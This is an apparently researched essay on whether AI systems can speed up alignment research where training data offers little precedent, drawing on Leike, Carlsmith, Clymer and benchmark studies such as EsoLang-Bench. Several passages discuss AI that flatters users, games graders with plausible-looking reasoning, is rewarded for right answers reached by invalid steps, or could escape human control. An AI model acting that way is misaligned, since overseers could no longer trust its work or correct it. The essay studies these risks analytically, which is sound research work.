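# Can AI systems speed up alignment research when that research has little precedent in training data?

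## Background: alignment research, language models and what counts as unfamiliar work

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The field is young, and some of its leading researchers want AI systems to take over much of the work. Those systems learn mostly from examples that people have produced, so they may help least where few examples exist. In alignment, that may be where people most need help. Something similar already happens in ordinary use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

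### How a language model learns

A language model takes in a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. It uses a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Training sets these weights, so programmers don't write grammar or chemistry into the network. A training program shows the network some text with the next word hidden, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word a more likely prediction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the predictions are close to random, and they improve as the network processes more text.

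This stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The network learns abstract features of its data, which let it handle inputs that were not in that data. A model can therefore finish a sentence that nobody has written before. To do so, it draws on precedent, meaning material in the training data that resembles the task closely enough to help. Developers stop adding data at some date, known as the model's knowledge cutoff. Anything published later can reach the model only as input, for instance when it searches the web or a user pastes in a manual.

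In a second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the scores reflect human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can often score attempts by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method needs a reliable scorer but no worked solutions, so a model can in principle become good at a kind of problem that people have rarely solved in writing, but only if someone can build a scorer for it. OpenAI's chief scientist observes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than those that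 are hard to quantify.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with little human input. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next command. Developers call this software a scaffold. It also supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. With a code editor and a terminal, an agent can write an experiment, run it, read the error message if it crashes, fix the code and try again.

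### What alignment researchers do

A researcher's week includes reading papers, choosing a question, writing and running experiment code, and going through the results, which often means reading long transcripts of what a model did. It also includes arguing with colleagues about what a result means, or whether a term such as "deception" refers to one thing or several.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's mistaken belief. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes it among ten widely studied failures and describes how humans fix such failures as a slow loop. A researcher working on sycophancy reads what others have tried, picks tests that measure it, and scores an unmodified model to get a baseline. The researcher then thinks of a fix, such as training the model on conversations in which the user insists on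 something false and the assistant politely keeps to the correct answer. The researcher writes the code, trains a small model, and scores it again.

A better score alone shows little. The model may have learned the quirks of the tests, so the researcher also needs a held-out test, one not used to develop the method. The fix may also have damaged the model in other ways, which is why Chen and his co-authors also test general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. These tests leave some questions open, such as whether the improvement will carry over to real conversations, or where reasonable deference to a user ends and sycophancy begins.

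Some of these activities are easier to automate than others. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who then co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, distinguished ordinary machine-learning engineering (implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results) from deciding which experiments are worth running. He expected AI in general to become very good at the engineering. He thought the particular job of alignment researchers would be to automate the deciding, which he considered a large part of the work because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising. Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to tell which questions, proposals and experiments are worth pursuing.

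### The proposal to hand the work over

Leike had set out the underlying plan in March 2022 in *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022). The title borrows the business term "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike argued that people need not solve alignment completely themselves, and could instead aim for an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines can work faster than people and try more things in parallel.

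Leike wrote that alignment had more good projects than researchers to pursue them, so a system of this kind would let organisations turn computing power into progress. Leike also argued that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one, so a researcher could generate a hundred ideas with a model, or a million, and keep the best. But a million ideas are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one is best. Leike replied that people who cannot recognise a good proposal from a machine, even with AI assistance, would also fail to recognise one from a colleague. That is fair, but showing that the difficulty also applies to human proposals does not make it smaller. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that machine-made errors would be harder to spot than human ones.

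OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made the idea company strategy. AI systems would take over more and more of the work while human researchers moved towards reviewing it. The three also listed ways the plan could fail, including that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless it was aligned first, in which case its help would come too late.

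Carlsmith sets a higher bar for an alignment MVP in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defining it as AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and then use its help for the rest. People could still check the work of AI that met this bar.

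The question is urgent because AI systems that help with alignment research may equally help to build more powerful AI. Leike conceded in 2022 that most of the time in empirical alignment research goes on the same activities as other machine-learning research. Carlsmith describes the dangerous case as one in which AI labour advances capabilities quickly while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans. By September 2026 this had become a near-term concern for OpenAI. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, within the first of the company's three priorities, and calls that priority by far the most urgent.

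AI systems have already taken over some of the work of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported that the company's Claude models wrote almost all of his team's research code, ran standard workflows mostly on their own and did most of the transcript reading. He was less sure about research judgment, which he thought might still hold automation back.

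### Three kinds of missing precedent, and a separate problem

People who say that alignment research has little precedent can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the task calls for a **new answer**, one that is not in the training data, even if related work is plentiful. Nearly all research is like this. A good example is the problem that Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave to a team of agents. A small, weak model labels some data, making mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The goal is for the strong model to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The arrangement stands in for a future in which people supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

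(strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a new method that brings the strong model to 75 has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Nobody had written down the best method, but earlier papers described several starting points.

A **new method** is a technique or codebase that came out after the model's training data was collected. Wen and colleagues released their experimental environment in April 2026. A model with a 2025 knowledge cutoff would have to use functions and file layouts it has never seen, even to run a well-known older technique in that environment. This unfamiliarity may be the easiest kind to overcome, because the agent can read the files.

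A **thin literature** has few examples of any kind, including examples of good work. Leike told Filan that he would like to see a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees for aligning superintelligence, but that he did not know what a solution to that problem would look like and did not think anyone did. A model working on such a guarantee can draw on mathematics in general, but it has few finished examples to learn from. Carlsmith lists this kind of scarcity among the reasons automation might fail.

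How hard a result is to check is separate from all of these. A task is checkable if a test, a metric or a proof checker can score its result reliably and with little effort. Other tasks lack clear criteria of success, yet people still judge them well. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *hard-to-supervise* only if it lacks clear criteria and human judgment of it is also systematically flawed.

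One of their examples is adding up evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that each of two tests would miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, both tests will miss it one time in a hundred. If both tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may both miss it one time in ten, in which case the second test adds nothing. Real evidence falls somewhere in between, and nobody has a known correct answer to check an estimate against. Another of their examples is deciding how much can be inferred from a good result on an honesty test about the behaviour of a far more capable system.

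The four properties often occur together in alignment, but they need not, as these tasks show.

| Task | New answer? | New method? | Thin literature? | Hard to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a better way to train a strong model on a weak model's labels | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run an older technique in a codebase released after the knowledge cutoff | No, in substance | Yes | No | No |
| Prove a guarantee about a training algorithm for alignment | Yes | No | Yes | No, for the proof itself |
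| Combine many imperfect tests into a verdict on a new model's safety | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Settle an old dispute in philosophy | No, the rival answers are in print | No | No | Yes |

The entry for the proof needs a qualification, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people must judge whether those assumptions fit a real AI system, which may be hard. Philosophy is the most useful case for telling whether models fail because examples are scarce or because there is no scorer. Its literature is enormous, but Carlsmith uses it as a standard example of a field where people have little to rely on except thinking about the question, and where they have a weak record of reaching agreement. If models do poorly at philosophy, a shortage of text is unlikely to be the reason. Failure at a safety verdict is much harder to interpret, since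 either explanation could apply.

### What "speed up" can mean

The simplest meaning of "speed up" is how many times faster a given piece of research gets done with AI than without it. Elapsed time can fall even as total labour rises. Wen and colleagues' agents put in 800 hours of work within five days because nine of them ran in parallel. One agent working around the clock would have needed more than a month.

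Output per researcher is a broader measure, and it usually grows by less than the speed-up on single tasks. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if coding fills half of a researcher's week and becomes ten times faster, the week's work goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The same arithmetic explains why Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks. If AI did 99 per cent of the work in almost no time, output could rise a hundredfold, and at 99.9 per cent a thousandfold. In his January 2026 essay he noted that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction were five per cent and people kept making those decisions, output could grow at most twentyfold, however fast everything else became.

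Leike also reported an informal poll from late 2025, in which alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that the tools made each remaining researcher about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. This rough estimate reflects what managers believed, and several newer models have been released since the poll.

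The plans to automate alignment research depend most on a third quantity, the progress of the field, meaning how soon researchers learn to align more capable systems and to tell whether they have succeeded. Extra experiments add little to that progress if they address the wrong questions or nobody can tell which results to trust. The pace of capabilities research also matters because the same tools speed it up. Leike expected alignment research to gain more than capabilities research from equal automation because its community is much smaller. Even if he is right, alignment researchers could produce several times as much work and still have too little time.

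## Theory: why scarce examples might or might not hold models back

One reason to expect little help with unfamiliar work is that training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. A pattern that appears a million times in the training text produces a million adjustments towards predicting it, while one that appears ten times produces only ten, which adjustments for other text may partly undo. If this is how models learn, they should do worse on rare tasks even when those tasks are no harder than common ones.

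### Rare tasks and rare facts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, pairs of tasks that are equally difficult but not equally common online. One pair used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2, because web forums often use it to hide spoilers. Both models did much better with 13, although a person who can undo one shift can undo the other. GPT-4 also correctly translated 42 per cent of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23 per cent into a rare variant.

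Some of the wrong answers read perfectly well. Given an enciphered sentence about something that had not been planned from the beginning, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and his co-authors explain such errors with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. Only one answer fits an enciphered message, so the second factor would not matter if a model could judge the fit perfectly. Because the model judges it imperfectly, several candidates remain plausible, and it tends to choose the more common text. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. A research assistant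 with this bias would tend to favour familiar wrong conclusions over unusual correct ones.

Models also do worse on facts that rarely appear in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of quiz questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were ten thousand. To check whether the rare questions were simply harder, the researchers compared the models with people who could read the background text. The people's accuracy was highest on the rare questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents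 relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that those documents had caused the earlier success. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts.

### What newer models changed

Both studies are now out of date as measurements of what models can do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters, the rarer task, with 99.9 per cent.

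Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made some of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also produced far more reasoning text for the rare cipher and acronyms than for the common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. On easy tasks, then, rarity made o1 use more computing time, and on harder ones it still lowered accuracy. This fits the original claim, which was that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible.

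The evidence on facts is less settled. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts tested. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of rare facts (those from little-visited pages) and 99.5 per cent of popular ones. When asked about the stored facts without the surrounding text, and without reasoning first, it produced only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, against 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Letting the model reason first cut that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

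Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They asked five open models about each of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia eight times, in both Arabic and English. They called a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right, and 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown to each model. Extra reasoning raised the share of Arabic facts that one model, Gemma-4-12B, knew from 6.5 to only 9 per cent. The models also tended to miss the same facts, so asking a second model would seldom have supplied a missing one.

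The two results conflict less than they seem to. Aijaz and colleagues tested open models with 8 to 120 billion weights on more obscure facts. They inferred that the models lacked the unknown facts, partly because the right answer almost never appeared in eight attempts. But they did not run Calderon and colleagues' test for storage, so the models might have produced some of those facts if given the original text. Either way, a user without that text gets no answer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also reports persistent failures on rare knowledge, even though larger models have improved on average.

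How far this applies to research depends on whether the model can work out what it has not memorised. Nobody can deduce a poet's birthplace, but anyone who understands a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places can work out one that shifts them by 2. Alignment research involves both kinds of knowledge. A careful reasoner can design a sound control experiment without having seen it before, but cannot deduce that a laboratory tried the same idea three years ago, found that it failed and never published the result.

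### Carlsmith's version of the argument

Carlsmith applies the worry about scarcity to alignment. Because the field is young, developers have few examples of good research to train a model to imitate, and few experts whose ratings they could use to reward it for good research. The ratings may also conflict, since researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith asks whose judgment would define the standard of a top human expert.

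Scarce examples could leave a model unable to produce good alignment research, which is a capability problem. They could also make it harder for developers to get that research out of a model that is capable of it, which is an elicitation problem. For example, a model might be able to tell a strong argument from a weak one but by default write at the level of an average forum post, because its training data contained so many such posts. Thousands of expert ratings might fix this, if enough experts had the time to provide them.

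Carlsmith concentrates on elicitation because he expects models to become capable of alignment research. He argues that an AI system able to escape human control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, and would probably need to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. Somebody will therefore probably have a capable enough model before control is lost. This is only mildly reassuring, because the capability might come shortly before the danger, and Carlsmith grants that how early it comes matters a great deal. He thinks the shortage of data is a more pressing problem for alignment research than for other ways of using AI to make AI safer. He offers no special remedy for it and allows that it could be a fundamental barrier.

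Records of the step-by-step process of alignment research are scarcer than published work. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research*, a forum post that calls for collecting such records, points out that researchers have already published many papers, posts and comments. But a finished paper rarely includes the ideas its authors dropped or the time they lost to problems such as a mislabelled dataset.

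This gap matters for one approach Carlsmith considers, which is to train a model to imitate a trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob. The imitation would have to be close enough that people could rely on the model to act as Bob would, even where they cannot check its work. Carlsmith leaves open whether this is possible without access to Bob's thoughts, and whether Bob has written enough to train on. One person's papers and posts are a very small dataset by the standards of language models.

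### Reading instead of remembering

A model may not need to have seen a subject in training if it can read about it when needed. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a search system placed a relevant document in the prompt, the model's performance depended much less on how often the subject had appeared in its training data. The search systems did slightly worse on rare subjects.

Reading may be enough for an agent to learn a new method, but a thin literature is harder to overcome. An agent could read every paper in a subfield that has only thirty, but those papers can't replace thousands of examples of good and bad research decisions, and they leave out whatever researchers never wrote down.

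A model also has to use what it reads. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested models on tasks that combined simple skills, with examples of those skills in the prompt. Success depended heavily on recognising that a task combined skills and on matching each skill to the right step.

### Training without human examples

Reinforcement learning with an automatic scorer seems to remove the need for precedent altogether, but it can only strengthen attempts that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

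1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 72 per cent. If the chance per attempt is 0.01 per cent, that falls to about 1.3 per cent, and the training program has almost nothing to reinforce. The model needs some initial ability, and most of that comes from pre-training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pre-training data from a setting is needed for models to transfer their skills to it. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Problems with the same underlying calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting made up little or none of the pre-training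 data, and appeared there only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. When the rare setting made up none of the pre-training data, or 0.1 per cent of it, the models failed to transfer their skills to that setting. At 1 per cent they transferred them well, even to the hardest problems.

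Alignment research surely makes up far less than 1 per cent of a large model's training data. It may still be above the threshold, because the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. One per cent of the experiment's 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) is about 100 million tokens, a tiny share of a modern dataset. Most of the skills involved in alignment research, such as programming, statistics and careful argument, are also common elsewhere. We therefore can't infer much about alignment from the 1 per cent figure, but it is informative that a small amount of exposure made the difference between failure and success in the experiment.

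The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The models had learned problems of two to ten operations in pre-training. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations also improved their results on problems of 15 to 20, but the gains vanished when the training problems were too far beyond what the models could already do. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the difficulty in stages, since problems that were once too hard become usable as the model improves. They also use the finding to explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability. Researchers who found that it doesn't had mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training already covers well, while those who found large gains had used tasks with little coverage.

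Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether this kind of training can produce a new approach to a problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes small models that made almost no progress on artificial programming puzzles for a long time and then improved abruptly, and it interprets this as evidence that the models discovered new procedures. But in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most of the mathematics problems that required a new strategy. Longer training or a few lucky early successes might explain the difference.

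All of this depends on a trustworthy scorer. A model can reach a correct final answer through invalid reasoning, and a scorer that checks only the answer will reward it. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct intermediate steps, first-attempt accuracy on harder problems rose by 4 to 5 per cent. They could do this because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step, whereas nobody knows the correct steps for an open question in alignment.

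### Recombining familiar parts

Much new research combines existing ideas and methods. An alignment experiment, for example, may apply a standard training method and a standard statistical test to a question nobody has asked. No training set could cover every combination, since even ten basic skills arranged in sequences of five give 100,000 possibilities. If models can combine skills freely, the scarcity of alignment research in their training data should matter little, as long as the skills it requires are common elsewhere.

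Small models do not combine skills as freely as this argument requires. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Practice on single operations did not reliably help with sequences, but practice on sequences helped with both. This is partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about one time in five. The intermediate results of a long task may also differ from anything in the single-operation training. The models trained on single operations did worst on tasks that split into several branches and merged the results at the end, where their accuracy soon fell almost to zero.

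*OMEGA* reports a similar result in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that required both. A few examples of combining skills may be enough to change this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five parts after they had studied some two-part problems. Models that had studied only the separate parts did not improve at all. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier experiment by Yuan and others, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

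Developers can also create training problems by combining existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next, which keeps the final answer easy to score. Training on two-part problems improved results on three-part ones. Published machine learning research may already serve a similar purpose for alignment, because it contains many complete projects that run from a question through an experiment to an analysis. These experiments on lists and arithmetic cannot show whether such projects are close enough to alignment research to help.

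### Trial and error

An agent can also produce the examples that the literature lacks by making its own attempts and keeping whatever improves its results. Wen and colleagues let agents do this for the problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, and Chen and colleagues let agents do it for alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure.

Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment research suits this approach unusually well. Unlike biologists studying mice, alignment researchers can examine and alter a model's internals directly, run experiments at the speed of computers, and do many of them with less computing power than capabilities research needs.

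A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought this too optimistic. The commenter argued that in some experiments, researchers are probably not measuring what they think they are, and that it takes conceptual work to find out which experiments those are. Training on experimental results would then produce a good researcher only by luck. If this is right, an agent could run ten thousand trials against a flawed honesty test and get better only at that test.

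### Garbage in, garbage out

Joshua Clymer's forum post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) centres on the same difficulty. Clymer describes an objection drawn from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of automated alignment research. The objection is that people want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they cannot show a model the right answers and will end up rewarding whatever looks right to them. The model will then reproduce their mistakes.

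People only have to grade the research, not produce it, but this advantage may be small. Clymer recalls how confused people were in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was right about how suddenly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and it was hard to tell whose were correct. People could find research by AI systems just as hard to judge.

Clymer answers that graders can reward good habits of inquiry, such as changing one's view in response to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties, without knowing the right conclusion. To limit bias, graders should set questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. Developers would then rely on the agent applying these habits to questions that nobody can grade.

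To check whether they do, he also proposes that developers leave everything written after 2020 out of the training data and see how much of the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 the agents can discover on their own. The experiment would be expensive, but it would bear directly on the question of precedent, because the agents could learn only from the much smaller literature that existed by 2020. It would still favour results that people later recognised as important, so it would reveal less about work that is hard to judge even in hindsight.

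The proposal depends on agents making an honest effort, roughly as a human colleague would, and continuing to do so as the work gets harder. Clymer concedes that training might instead teach them to make their reasoning look reasonable to graders. One commenter added that critics who predict "slop" mean work with subtle faults that is hard to tell from good work, not work that is plainly bad. In the commenter's experience, finding and fixing a model's mistakes in mathematics or unusual code seemed to take longer than starting from scratch.

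Another commenter thought that AI could greatly speed up safety work without matching human researchers. Systems that could complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might make the work five to ten times faster if they were cheap and quick enough. A critic replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90 per cent of the work. That figure is roughly right, since a fivefold gain requires automating at least 80 per cent of the work and a tenfold gain at least 90. Their underlying disagreement was about what alignment research consists of. The commenter expected ordinary experiments to achieve a great deal, while the critic thought the field needed a deep understanding of intelligence and agency.

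### Three hypotheses and what they predict

These arguments suggest different explanations for why a model might help little with alignment research. One is that the model has seen too few similar examples. If so, it should help less on topics with less literature, even where there is a good way to score results. Another is that nobody can tell good results from bad ones on some tasks, a problem that a large literature won't solve.

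The remaining possibility is that the model lacks context that its human colleagues have about the particular project, such as which approaches the laboratory has already tried, why a strange line of code is there, or what decision the result will inform. Missing context is easy to mistake for missing precedent, since in both cases the model has not seen something it needs. But a colleague can supply context in an afternoon by sharing notes and files, while a mature research literature takes much longer to produce.

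To tell whether scarce precedent or difficult checking holds models back, researchers need tasks that have only one of these problems. Both hypotheses predict success on tasks with neither problem and failure on tasks with both. Philosophy has plentiful precedent but is hard to check, while EsoLang-Bench, which sets programming problems in obscure languages, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, have little precedent but are easy to check. To test whether missing context is the problem, researchers need to compare the same task with and without the relevant background information.

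The hypotheses can also be true together. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that easy checking can compensate for scarce examples, but only once a model has seen enough of them to succeed occasionally. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if it alone is true.

| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful precedent** | *Example: improving a well-studied training method.* Precedent is the limit: much help. Checking is the limit: much help. Context is the limit: much help on self-contained problems, less inside an undocumented private codebase. | *Example: settling an old dispute in philosophy.* Precedent is the limit: much help. Checking is the limit: little help, or polished work of uncertain value. Context is the limit: much help, since the arguments are in print. |
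| **Thin precedent** | *Example: solving problems in an obscure programming language.* Precedent is the limit: little help, even with many attempts. Checking is the limit: much help after training on scored tasks or repeated attempts. Context is the limit: much help once the model has the manual or can explore. | *Example: judging whether a new kind of model is safe.* Precedent is the limit: little help until the literature grows. Checking is the limit: little help even then. Context is the limit: much help once the model has the test records and the developers' reasoning. |

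## Experiments that make tasks unfamiliar on purpose

McCoy and colleagues compared how models handle common and rare ciphers of the same difficulty, which is the most direct kind of test of whether unfamiliarity makes a model fail. Experiments like this usually need artificial tasks, because real topics with small literatures differ from well-studied ones in many other ways. Benchmarks made from recent research code, such as ResearchCodeBench, are more realistic but don't hold difficulty constant.

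In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 and other models to add numbers in base nine instead of base ten, or to predict what a program would do if Python numbered list items from one instead of zero. They also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. The models often did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the originals. Those models are now several generations old, and more recent experiments have used even less familiar tasks.

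### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to multiplying matrices, in each of five esoteric languages. Programmers invented these languages as curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single symbol. A Befunge-98 program occupies a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move through it in four directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The code-sharing site GitHub lists 684,596 public projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, so the esoteric languages are about 340 to 60,000 times rarer there.

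The simplest problem is to print a greeting. In Python the solution is

`print("Hello World!")`

and in Befunge-98 it is

`"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@`

The Befunge program first puts the text on a stack in reverse order. A stack is a pile from which the last item added comes off first. Execution then runs back and forth over the symbols between the text and the final `@`, printing one character on each pass. When the stack is empty, execution reaches the `@` and stops.

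A model got credit for a problem only if its program produced exactly the right output on six tests. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, the best result for any of the five models was nine out of 80, and every solved problem came from the easiest quarter.

Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting strategies, all of which included the language's manual. One added three solved examples, which raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. Another ran the model's program on the tests, returned the results and let the model revise its answer up to five times. The remaining strategies used further model calls to add a critic, or a planner and a critic. Independent retries helped little. With eight attempts at each problem, GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5 to 8.8 per cent.

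A later experiment with the same problems points to an explanation other than scarce precedent for these failures. The earlier results alone had suggested scarce precedent, because the models failed even though the tasks were easy to check and they had the manual. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran GPT-5.4 and five other models as agents. Each agent could write files, keep them from one problem to the next, and run code any number of times. It could submit up to three solutions per problem, and after each submission it received only the number of hidden tests passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs code in the language, was too slow.

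GPT-5.4 took part in both experiments, and the table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Manual and three solved examples | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
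| Revisions with advice from a critic | 3.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Revisions with a planner and a critic | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Agent with files and unlimited test runs | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | not tested | 100 |

The model was the same, so extra training on the languages cannot explain the jump in the last row. Much of the improvement in Brainfuck came from agents writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which nobody had told them to do. For the problem of adding two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Brainfuck has no named variables, so anyone writing it directly must keep track of which memory cell holds which number. The Python program did this automatically.

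When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. For GPT-5.4, generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python. For Opus, the Rust generators worked somewhat less well. GPT-5.4 had solved at most five Brainfuck problems in the earlier experiment, so running and revising code freely seems to account for some of the improvement, and writing in a familiar language for most of the rest.

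This also shows that the original comparison did not isolate unfamiliarity. The Python and Brainfuck versions of a problem call for the same algorithm, but the Brainfuck solution may be hundreds of times longer and much easier to get wrong, so some of the gap was due to difficulty. Sharma and Chopra anticipated this objection and argued that difficulty alone should not reduce scores to almost nothing, because models can solve olympiad mathematics. But a model that is good at proofs can still make mistakes in a program of 24,500 symbols. The scores don't follow rarity closely either. Befunge-98, with 86 projects on GitHub, had the best results in the first experiment, while Whitespace, with 125, had the worst. Sharma and Chopra accept that separating difficulty from unfamiliarity would take an invented language of matched complexity, whose presence in the training data researchers could control.

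Unfamiliarity still mattered a lot for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from popular Python projects, the six models scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another. On the esoteric languages, their averages ranged from 11.3 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Good results on familiar work therefore poorly predicted how a model would do in an unfamiliar language.

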